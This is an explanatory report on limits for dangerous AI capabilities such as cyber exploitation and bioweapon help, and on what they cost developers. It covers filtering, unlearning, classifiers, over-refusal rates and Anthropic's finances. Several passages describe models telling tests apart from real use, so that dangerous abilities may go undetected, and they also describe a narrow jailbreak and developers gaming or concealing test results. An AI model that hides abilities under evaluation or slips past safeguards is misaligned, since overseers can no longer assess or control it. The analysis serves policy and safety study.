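# Mandated limits on dangerous AI capabilities: what they cost developers and why developers comply

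## What a capability limit is and how a developer can respond to one

A capability limit is a requirement or a promise that an AI system will not have, or will not provide, a specified dangerous ability above a specified level. The ability might be breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Most such limits are still voluntary promises by companies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that risk management in the field remains largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. In June 2026 the US government intervened directly, first issuing an order against one developer's released models and then making a request about another developer's unreleased model.

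### Dangerous abilities and their ordinary uses

Most software contains flaws, and an attacker who finds one can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. According to The Edge Singapore, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned in April 2026 that its new system Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to.

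Biological weapons are a concern because an AI model could supply the scarce expertise needed to make them. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes a model that could stand in for an expert adviser and so let more people produce and release such a weapon. Company policies follow the same idea. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, includes this definition. The same model would add less compared with the tools of 2026, so the choice of baseline matters. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies put extra safeguards on models they released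 in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help.

Most of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. A defender has to find a software flaw before repairing it, and does so by reading code the same way an attacker does. In biology, one test proposed in the Carnegie Endowment primer has volunteers carry out the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless substitute for the pathogen, which works only because the steps are much the same. A limit on the skill will therefore also affect people who work on vaccines. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from the categories it tracks as dangerous.

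### If-then commitments

Many company limits are what the Carnegie Endowment primer calls if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. In the primer's worked example, capability X, the "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has that ability, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain a copy. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

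People who expect the dangerous ability soon and people who expect it never to arrive can agree on the rule, which is part of its appeal. It requires safeguards once the ability appears and little spending beyond testing until then.

The testing is hard, though, because nobody can run the ideal experiment. It would give novices a laboratory and the model, then compare their success at making a weapon with that of a control group without the model. Developers mostly use quick question sets instead. These are easier than the real task, so a model that does poorly on them probably can't do the real task, but one that does well may not be able to either. To be safe, some policies require the safeguards when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, so the limit in practice is somewhat lower than the stated one.

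Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting release, and eight give conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy has two capability levels. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" needs them during development.

### The forms a limit can take

Suppose a developer can build a model that, like Mythos, can find and exploit software flaws. The effect of a limit on the developer and its customers depends on the form the limit takes.

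Removal keeps the ability out of the model, either by filtering the training data or by unlearning (further training meant to erase a skill). Anthropic partly took this approach with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that it released the week after its warning about Mythos. During training it experimented with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber abilities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. A customer who asks such a model to check their own code gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal, and neighbouring skills may suffer too. The developer has no stronger version of that model to sell, even to a hospital's security team. But it has less to fear from theft, because anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can undo its training to refuse but cannot as easily restore a missing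 skill.

Blocking leaves an ability in the model but stops its use. Anthropic's Fable 5, which went on general release in June 2026, automatically hands certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Claude Fable 5 is here* cites Anthropic's figure that at least 95% of sessions never use the weaker model. That average may not hold for a security firm, whose ordinary work resembles the requests the filter is meant to catch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users complained the safeguards were too broad. Blocking legitimate requests is usually called over-refusal.

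Blocking also takes work and loses the developer some goodwill. Anthropic, government bodies and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release. The company also began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data, which it says has real downsides for its relationship with them. Even so, blocking is imperfect, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently resist every jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

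Under restricted access, the developer offers the ability only to users it has vetted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and the company released it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic had restricted the first Mythos in a similar way in April through Project Glasswing, which Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) describes as a way for security professionals to prepare their defences. The developer keeps some of the revenue but has to decide who counts as a defender. A competent security team that is not on the list can use only the public version.

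A development ceiling is broader because it limits general capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the flaw-finding model exceeded the ceiling, the developer could not yet build it or the better coding assistant that the same training would have produced. Its customers would keep using existing models and would never see a refusal.

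Under a compulsory delay, a developer can still build and release a capability, but later. The delay can apply to release, so that customers get the flaw-finder some weeks after it is ready, or to earlier work inside the company. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked Congress for an internal delay of 60 to 90 days for every leading developer. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would voluntarily start pretraining its next model, the initial stage of training, at least six weeks late, in January. He called six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also disclosed a separate pause in the general release of new models until the filters against misuse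 improve, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. That pause has no fixed length and ends when a safeguard is good enough, so it is closer to an if-then commitment than to a simple delay.

### Limits and duties of process

A duty of process requires the developer to do or disclose something, such as filing reports, running tests or admitting auditors, but does not change the product. Much recent law imposes such duties. The part of California's Senate Bill 53 that METR quotes requires a large developer to write and publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and lets the developer choose those thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least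 one that the model has not reached. Neither of these requirements would by itself take a flaw-finding model off the market.

The distinction is less clear in two cases. Senate Bill 53 also obliges a developer to "implement" and "comply with" its published framework, so a company that writes a capability limit into that document seems to turn its own promise into a legal duty, which might lead it to promise less. And a test becomes a limit once somebody has the power to stop a release because of the result. In June 2026, Amodei asked for both mandatory testing for cyber, biological and other severe risks and a government able to block dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

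### Stringency, specification and enforcement

A limit can be called "tough" for its stringency, its specification or its enforcement. Stringency is how much the developer must do or give up. For example, a ban on writing exploits is less stringent than a ban on finding flaws at all. Specification is the wording of the limit and the tests that determine whether the developer has met it. Someone has to choose the test, the tools the model may use and how hard testers try to draw out the ability, since a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. Enforcement is how likely a breach is to be discovered and what the consequences are for the developer.

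On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. The order was very stringent and was backed by export control law, but it specified little. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that the same standard, applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases, which is a complaint about stringency. It also objected that the process was neither transparent nor clear, a fault that a less stringent order could also have had. This account comes from the company subject to the order, and officials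 may have known more than they told it.

Anthropic's own delay in November is nearly the reverse case. The Tech Trenches post points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its security work is good enough. The demand may be real, but Anthropic both specifies and enforces it. The post does acknowledge one outside check, which is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

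### From mandated to voluntary

Statutes and binding orders from the executive branch are at the mandated end of the range. The directive of 12 June was one such order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

An executive order need not bind developers. Ten days earlier President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a classified test of cyber ability and a threshold above which a system becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, but lawyers were unsure how much protection this gave developers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity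 Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but backed by considerable institutional machinery. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* goes further and suggests that taking part may prove close to compulsory, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a developer's reputation.

A request is even less formal. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". No law required the company to agree, but it had just seen a rival lose two products to a government order. The legal form of a limit therefore doesn't show how much pressure a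 developer is under to accept it.

A limit can also be a condition of a contract. A bank or government department might buy a model only if the developer agrees that the model will not write exploits. A developer that breaks this agreement risks losing the sale and being sued for damages, rather than being fined.

In an industry agreement, competitors bind one another. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Altman as writing that the leading companies agreed, under the White House Accords, to establish safety standards and best practices. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards partly so that careful developers do not fall behind.

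A company's own policy is the most voluntary kind of limit. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, the company's head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed*. A company can also change its own requirements. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership decides after an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, and OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

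### What a developer can do about a limit

The simplest response is full compliance, which can go further than the rule requires. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it couldn't quickly sort customers by nationality. The interruption was temporary. Tech Trenches records successors to both models in November.

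Partial compliance means meeting only some of the demand. A developer might block obvious requests for exploits but leave a known bypass open because closing it would annoy too many paying customers. Every safeguard now in use has some weakness, so whether blocking counts as full or partial compliance depends on how the limit is specified.

A developer can also redesign the product so that it falls outside the rule. If the rule applies at a certain score on a cyber test, the developer can aim just below that score, or move the flaw-finding into a separate tool that the rule does not cover. Some redesigns make the model worse at attacks and therefore safer, as the rule-maker wanted, but others only lower its test score. The US government's decision to classify its cyber test presumably makes this second kind harder, because a developer cannot easily train a model towards questions the developer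 has not seen.

Concealment includes both hiding a result and not looking very hard for one. If testers put little effort into drawing out a model's abilities, the model will seem safer than it is, and outsiders will find it difficult to distinguish low effort from an honest failure to find those abilities. Developers can also mislead unintentionally. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which means dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

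Finally, the developer can leave the market, either by withdrawing the product from the country that imposes the limit or by giving up that line of work. Customers there, including defenders, lose the flaw-finder altogether, while people elsewhere may still be able to buy it.

A developer's choice among these depends first on how much the limit reduces its sales and product quality and how much time it takes up. It is less obvious whether a stricter limit, being more burdensome, also makes evasion or exit more likely, and how far better wording, better tests and better-chosen penalties can keep a developer to a limit it would rather not meet.

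## What a model loses when a dangerous capability is removed or blocked

Removing a dangerous ability changes the model for every customer, while blocking it means refusing some requests and using extra computing to check the rest. Studies of both methods often report losses close to zero, but that finding is much more reliable for some abilities than for others, and it depends on which losses the researchers measured.

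### The safety tax

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the usefulness a model loses when its developer makes it safer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a review of models that reason step by step, has a separate heading for it. Researchers measure the tax by giving the same tests of general ability to a model with and without the safeguard and comparing the scores. If the model gets 45% of the questions right without the safeguard and 43% with it, the tax on that test is two percentage points. A fuller measure also includes the extra computing the safeguard requires.

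The subtraction covers only the skills that somebody chose to test, and it leaves out lost sales and delay. It also counts any fall in the dangerous ability as a success, even where customers had a good use for it. Many studies rely on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are closely related to weapons work but not dangerous themselves. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a sample question about which viral vector (a virus that carries genes into cells) works well in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Someone developing a gene therapy needs to know that. If a model can no longer answer, the researcher records a safety gain and no loss of useful ability.

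A general test score measures the loss from blocking even less well. Few of the test's questions look dangerous, so a filter rarely interferes and the score barely changes. The loss falls on users whose legitimate requests trigger the filter, and the refusal rate on real traffic measures it better.

### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. Filtering removes hazardous text from that collection beforehand. The developer decides what counts as hazardous, uses labelled examples to build a classifier, drops every document that the classifier scores above a threshold, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. To measure what the model loses, researchers train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text and compare the two.

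O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, filtered out text related to biological threats. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic did the same for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous abilities. In the table, MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

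| Study | Model | Hazardous test | General tests | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | WMDP biology: from 43.0% to between 34.0% and 36.8%, depending on the filter | MMLU: from 44.9% to between 43.2% and 44.8% | Under 1% of training |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" size | WMDP: from 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose | Not stated |
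| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters | Two medical exams: down to about chance (largest models) | Slightly worse in biology, unchanged in other subjects | "A small fraction" of training |

WMDP questions have four options, so guessing scores 25% and only the score above that reflects knowledge. By this measure, Chen and colleagues removed a third of their model's knowledge of the subject (2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance). O'Brien and colleagues removed between a third and a half. Their filters may have removed more, because a model can score points through test-taking tricks. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a version of the test that hid the options from the model, filtering lowered scores from 36% to roughly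 chance.

O'Brien and colleagues used a filter with two stages. The first stage flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. Flagged documents went to the second stage, where a small language model classified them by meaning. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and were kept without going to the second stage. In the bluntest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection. In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but roughly half of the documents it caught were harmless. A random sample of its terms includes "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics".

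General scores still barely changed, with the filtered models averaging from half a point below the unfiltered one to nearly two points above it across four general tests. One reason may be that the researchers made up for the text they removed. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some documents so that every model saw the same amount of text, and Chen and colleagues drew their filtered collection from a larger pool. A developer that already uses all the good text it can find has no spare text to add and would probably lose more.

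Filtering the training data takes little computation compared with training the model. Training a model with P parameters takes about 6P operations for each token (a word or fragment of a word), while running a classifier with p parameters takes about 2p. Classifying every token therefore increases training computation by a fraction of about p/(3P). A 400-million-parameter classifier would add about 2% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the word list reduced this further because most documents never reached the classifier. For a model a hundred times larger, the same filter would add a hundredth of that percentage.

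Filtering errors may do more harm than the filtering itself, because the developer has to choose the filter before training begins. Rathi and Radford think a developer could add missing dual-use material back fairly efficiently through later training. Hazardous text that the filter missed is harder to deal with, because removing knowledge from a trained model works much less well than adding it.

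The filter's threshold determines how much useful knowledge it removes along with the hazardous kind. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the main losses were in ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and the more aggressive filters lowered performance across the board. A more capable classifier does not necessarily help. The one that did best on Chen and colleagues' artificial test documents was too expensive to run on the whole collection. When they used it as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on the test of hazardous knowledge than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differ from the artificial ones and that harm is hard to define in a short instruction.

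Rathi and Radford reduced the unintended loss of ability by filtering tokens instead of documents. A harmless article may contain one hazardous sentence, and dropping the whole article discards the useful text too. Their classifier labels each token in context, because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. Training then either keeps the marked tokens in the text without teaching the model to predict them, or replaces them with a blank. For the same loss of medical ability, models trained this way lost less ability in biology than models trained with whole documents removed.

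The effect also grew with model size. The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

A filtered model also has trouble distinguishing between topics within the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford could easily teach their filtered models to refuse medical questions, probably because unfamiliar text is easy to recognise. But the models' internal signals distinguished poorly between neurology and infectious disease, so a developer would find it harder to make them answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

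### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it avoids a second pretraining run. The developer assembles a "forget" set of hazardous text and a "retain" set of ordinary text, then trains the model further, aiming to worsen its performance on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model to increase its error on the forget set. Unlearning takes much less computing than pretraining, but it has to change parameters that also support useful knowledge.

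*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the gentler methods lowered scores on hazardous questions by only 1.6 points on average across three model families, which is within measurement error. When the researchers applied such methods more aggressively to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, its WMDP biology score fell to between 23% and 25%, which is what guessing would give. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell to between 20% and 29.5%, so the model had lost nearly everything else that test measures along with its biology.

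Their own method changes only about 3% of the parameters, those that contribute most to the hazardous answers. The model's MMLU score stayed within three points of the original. That loss is tolerable, though larger than the one O'Brien and colleagues found with filtering, and so far the evidence comes from the method's inventors.

How much a model appears to lose also depends on the test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, compared unlearning methods on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter open model, using WMDP questions on biology and cyberattack. On general questions, the model scored 57.5% after gradient ascent and 58.7% after their own method. Perplexity, a measure of text prediction in which lower is better, differed much more, at 26.8 after gradient ascent and 15.7 after their method.

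### How durable removal is

Teaching a model something it never learned is harder than restoring knowledge that later training suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues' models, pretrained on filtered data, withstood more than ten times as much further training on hazardous text as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. They point out, however, that the absolute amount of training was modest.

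Unlearned knowledge comes back more easily. In Li and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 35% on the cyber questions after gradient ascent and 60% after a little further training. Their own method held up much better on the Qwen model, where the cyber score rose only from 29.8% to 31.0%. Routine engineering can also weaken unlearning. Sadhu and colleagues found that compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, a normal step before release, raised hazardous-knowledge scores by several points with some unlearning methods. A developer that relies on unlearning therefore needs to repeat its safety tests after each such change.

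Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using hazardous information that somebody supplies with the question. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution for models whose weights anyone can download. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, then fail as models become more capable.

### Input and output classifiers

Developers can block an ability by training the model to refuse, or by placing separate classifiers around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version of the second approach. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. A language model then generates many examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these and a large pool of harmless text that helps reduce false alarms.

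An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, so the system can stop partway through. The output classifier can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent, while the input classifier can catch attempts to disguise an answer from the output classifier. When the company's view of the danger changes, it can revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

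In the 2025 system, the classifiers raised the share of real user traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to answer by 23.7%. That increase in computing is far larger than the one-off increase from filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, and it lasts for as long as the model is in use.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. Its classifiers evaluate an answer in the context of the whole conversation. The system also uses probes, small detectors that read signals the main model computes anyway. Most of the compute saving comes from checking in stages, so that a classifier that needs more compute examines only what a lighter one has flagged. OpenAI also starts with a fast classifier, which checks whether a request concerns biology.

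Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute per request, the second uses 20, and the first flags 5% of requests for the second. The average is then 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per request, a tenth of what it would take to run the second check every time. Anthropic reports that its system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run its full conversation classifier on everything. In December 2025 the company tested the new system on real traffic without acting on its verdicts, and it would have refused 0.05% of requests. That is about an eighth of the earlier 2025 figure, although the two measurements used different traffic. Both measurements come from Anthropic, which sells the models.

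### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% can mean many wrong refusals for each correct one. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and that a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests. In 100,000 requests, it blocks about 100 legitimate ones. If it also catches the harmful one, about 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

That ratio depends as much on how many requests are harmful as on the classifier. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the same classifier would block about one legitimate request for each harmful one. At the original 1 in 100,000, a false-alarm rate of 0.38% would give about 380 wrongly blocked requests for each harmful one, and 0.05% would give about 50. A developer might accept either ratio to stop a biological attack, but would find it much harder to justify for a minor offence.

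False alarms also mostly affect users whose ordinary work resembles the forbidden kind. If 1% of all requests were about biology and every false alarm occurred among them, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology requests were wrongly refused.

Long tasks are also more likely to be interrupted. If 0.05% of requests are blocked and the blocks are independent, a session of 100 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one block. Anthropic says at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fall back to the weaker model. That could reflect a very low block rate per request in long sessions or a much higher one in short sessions. The difference matters most for automated agents, which may send hundreds of requests to finish one job and can lose the whole job to a single refusal.

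### When narrow removal is nearly free

The filtering results suggest that a developer can remove a narrow ability with almost no loss of other abilities if it is separable, meaning that the text and parameters behind it contribute little to anything else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge is often separable because it comes from a small subset of documents. For example, a model is unlikely to infer from general reading which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment, so leaving the few papers that report them out of the training data removes that knowledge without affecting the model's ability in law or arithmetic.

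They contrast this with general tendencies such as toxic language, which need no special facts. Filtering has worked less well against these tendencies, and models sometimes resist harmful requests better if they have seen examples of bad behaviour in training.

Parts of virology are the best case for removal, because the average user loses almost nothing. The losses that Chen and colleagues found with aggressive filtering, and the slight loss in biology that Rathi and Radford found even with a precise filter, mainly affect people whose work borders on the removed subject. Even a perfect filter would cause some of this loss, because the same fact can be useful for both legitimate and dangerous work.

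It is also uncertain whether the result holds for leading models. The largest model in these studies had 6.9 billion parameters and answered fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful included in a prompt. A developer would then have to remove more neighbouring science from the training data to get the same protection, and the model would lose more useful knowledge.

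The ability to find software flaws is much harder to separate from ordinary coding skill. Developers can probably remove facts about particular attack tools, as they can facts about viruses, and Li and colleagues' method left a model scoring only about 30% on multiple-choice cyber questions. But answering such questions is a different skill from finding a flaw in unfamiliar code, which involves working out what the code does when it receives something its author didn't expect, such as an input that is too long. A model can learn to do this from ordinary programs, bug reports and repairs, which it also needs to become a good coding assistant. A filter would leave much of the dangerous skill intact unless it removed this material too, which would damage the product.

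None of the three filtering studies tested this case, since all of them chose subjects that consist largely of facts. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about a subject, while the developer wants to remove the text that builds the ability. The two largely coincide for virology but may have little in common for programming. Rathi and Radford also say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information in general.

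Blocking requests involves the same overlap, because a defender and an attacker may ask the same question about the same code. A strict threshold blocks ordinary debugging, and loosening it lets attacks through. Better classifiers can misread fewer requests, but they can't detect a purpose that the user never reveals. Developers can avoid this problem by restricting who has access, but that shrinks their market.

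The ability to do AI research is even harder to remove on its own. A model that could speed up the development of dangerous AI would need to write training code, design experiments and interpret the results. Those are the skills of a good programmer and a good scientist, which a developer sells to customers and uses in its own laboratory. Some specialised facts, such as unpublished training methods, may be worth withholding, but most of the risk comes from doing ordinary technical work very well. To bring that ability below a given level, a developer would probably have to limit the model's general ability in coding and science, much as a development ceiling would.

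## What the loss is worth to the developer

Two points lost on a general test may cost a developer nothing if customers don't notice, or a great deal if the drop puts a rival's model ahead. The cost is the profit the developer would make without the limit minus the profit it makes with it. Nobody can observe both, so any estimate depends on assumptions about sales that never happened. Anthropic has published the most useful figures. It filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026, ahead of its initial public offering, and added its third-quarter results a week later.

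### The parts of the cost

A capability limit can cost a developer money in six ways and benefit it in three:

net cost = (P + B + Q + D + S + R) − (T + L + A)

P is the profit on the prohibited use, and B is the profit on legitimate requests that the safeguards block by mistake. Q is the profit lost because the model is worse, and D is the profit lost because it comes out late. S is the cost of building and running the safeguards, and R is the cost of slower research inside the company. Among the gains, T is the extra business from customers who trust the developer more, L is the legal claims the developer avoids, and A is the other losses it avoids because fewer things go wrong.

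Every term measures profit rather than revenue, because refusing a request also saves the developer some computing. Some terms overlap, so if slower research delays the next model, the lost sales belong in D or R, but not both. The total can also be negative, in which case a developer that cared only about profit would adopt the limit without being asked.

P is probably small in biology, where few people would openly pay for help with a dangerous pathogen. It is larger in cyber, because companies lawfully hire specialists to break into their own networks, and those specialists would pay for a model that writes working exploits. Under a ban on writing exploits, the developer loses that business even if its safeguards make no errors.

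The value of the loss to the developer depends on how it charges. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), Anthropic bills mostly by use and expects to continue to. A refused request is therefore usually a lost sale. Fable 5 reduces the loss by passing blocked requests to a weaker model, whose answers Anthropic can presumably still charge for.

The direct loss is small. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion for the third quarter, or about $33.2 billion over nine months. If safeguards had refused 0.05% of requests, the rate Anthropic measured in its December 2025 test, and every request had been worth the same, the company would have lost about $17 million in revenue.

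Losing a customer altogether costs far more than losing the blocked requests. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue over the same nine months, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of the company's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. If refusals drove away one customer of that average size, the loss would be about 100 times the value of all the blocked requests.

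Q can be large because customers pay a premium for the best model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers. In August, open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of the platform's text traffic, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Anthropic could lose that premium if a removal method made Claude noticeably worse at coding. If it had to cut its prices by 5% to keep the same usage, it would lose about $0.85 billion a quarter.

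For S, the main expense is often computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That sum covers both training and answering customers. If half of it went on answering customers, classifiers that added 23.7% to that half, as Anthropic's first published system did, would cost about $1.1 billion over six months. Classifiers that added 1% would cost about $45 million, so cheaper screening can matter more financially than a lower refusal rate.

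The cost of safety research is harder to estimate. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that a draft of the prospectus didn't disclose the company's spending on it. Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Only part of that 6% belongs in S, because some safety research makes models follow instructions better, which customers will pay for.

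R could become the largest term for a limit on the ability to do AI research. In a reading of the prospectus, thezvi describes Anthropic's core plan as using its models to build better models, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if this fails. WPXI reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers believe AI help is much of the reason. If AI help accounted for the whole difference, a rule that stopped the company from using its models in research for six weeks would leave it with three weeks' worth of progress at its current pace.

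Such a rule may soon apply inside Anthropic. In the amended filing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Rijo, meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules.

### What the developer gains

The evidence for T is thin. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear, but wrote that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems. A hospital or a bank may well prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. But safeguards can also reduce trust. Thezvi lists the 30-day data retention that came with Fable 5 as a possible reason for Anthropic's weaker third quarter, along with unpopular models and a strong competitor.

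L and A are easier to identify but no easier to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a passage about how abilities the company discovers only after release might force it to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense." A limit that prevents such a withdrawal spares the developer both the lost sales and the expense of fixing the model.

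To value these gains, a developer multiplies the fall in the probability of an incident by what the incident would cost it. The result is usually lower than the benefit to society, because many victims of a cyberattack could never recover their losses from the company whose model helped the attacker.

A developer's own restraint also can't fully protect it. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A limit that binds every developer would therefore give Anthropic a larger A than the same limit adopted by Anthropic alone.

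Anthropic may comply with a limit even at a net cost. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. The founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could accept a cost that outside shareholders would refuse.

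### How much revenue depends on new models

Delay matters so much because AI models go out of date quickly. The newspaper Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue "last quarter" came from models less than six months old, without naming the quarter. In late October the phrase would normally mean July to September, but the accounts in the filing at that point stopped at the end of June. These models brought in at least $13.6 billion if the share refers to the third quarter, or at least $9.2 billion if it refers to the second.

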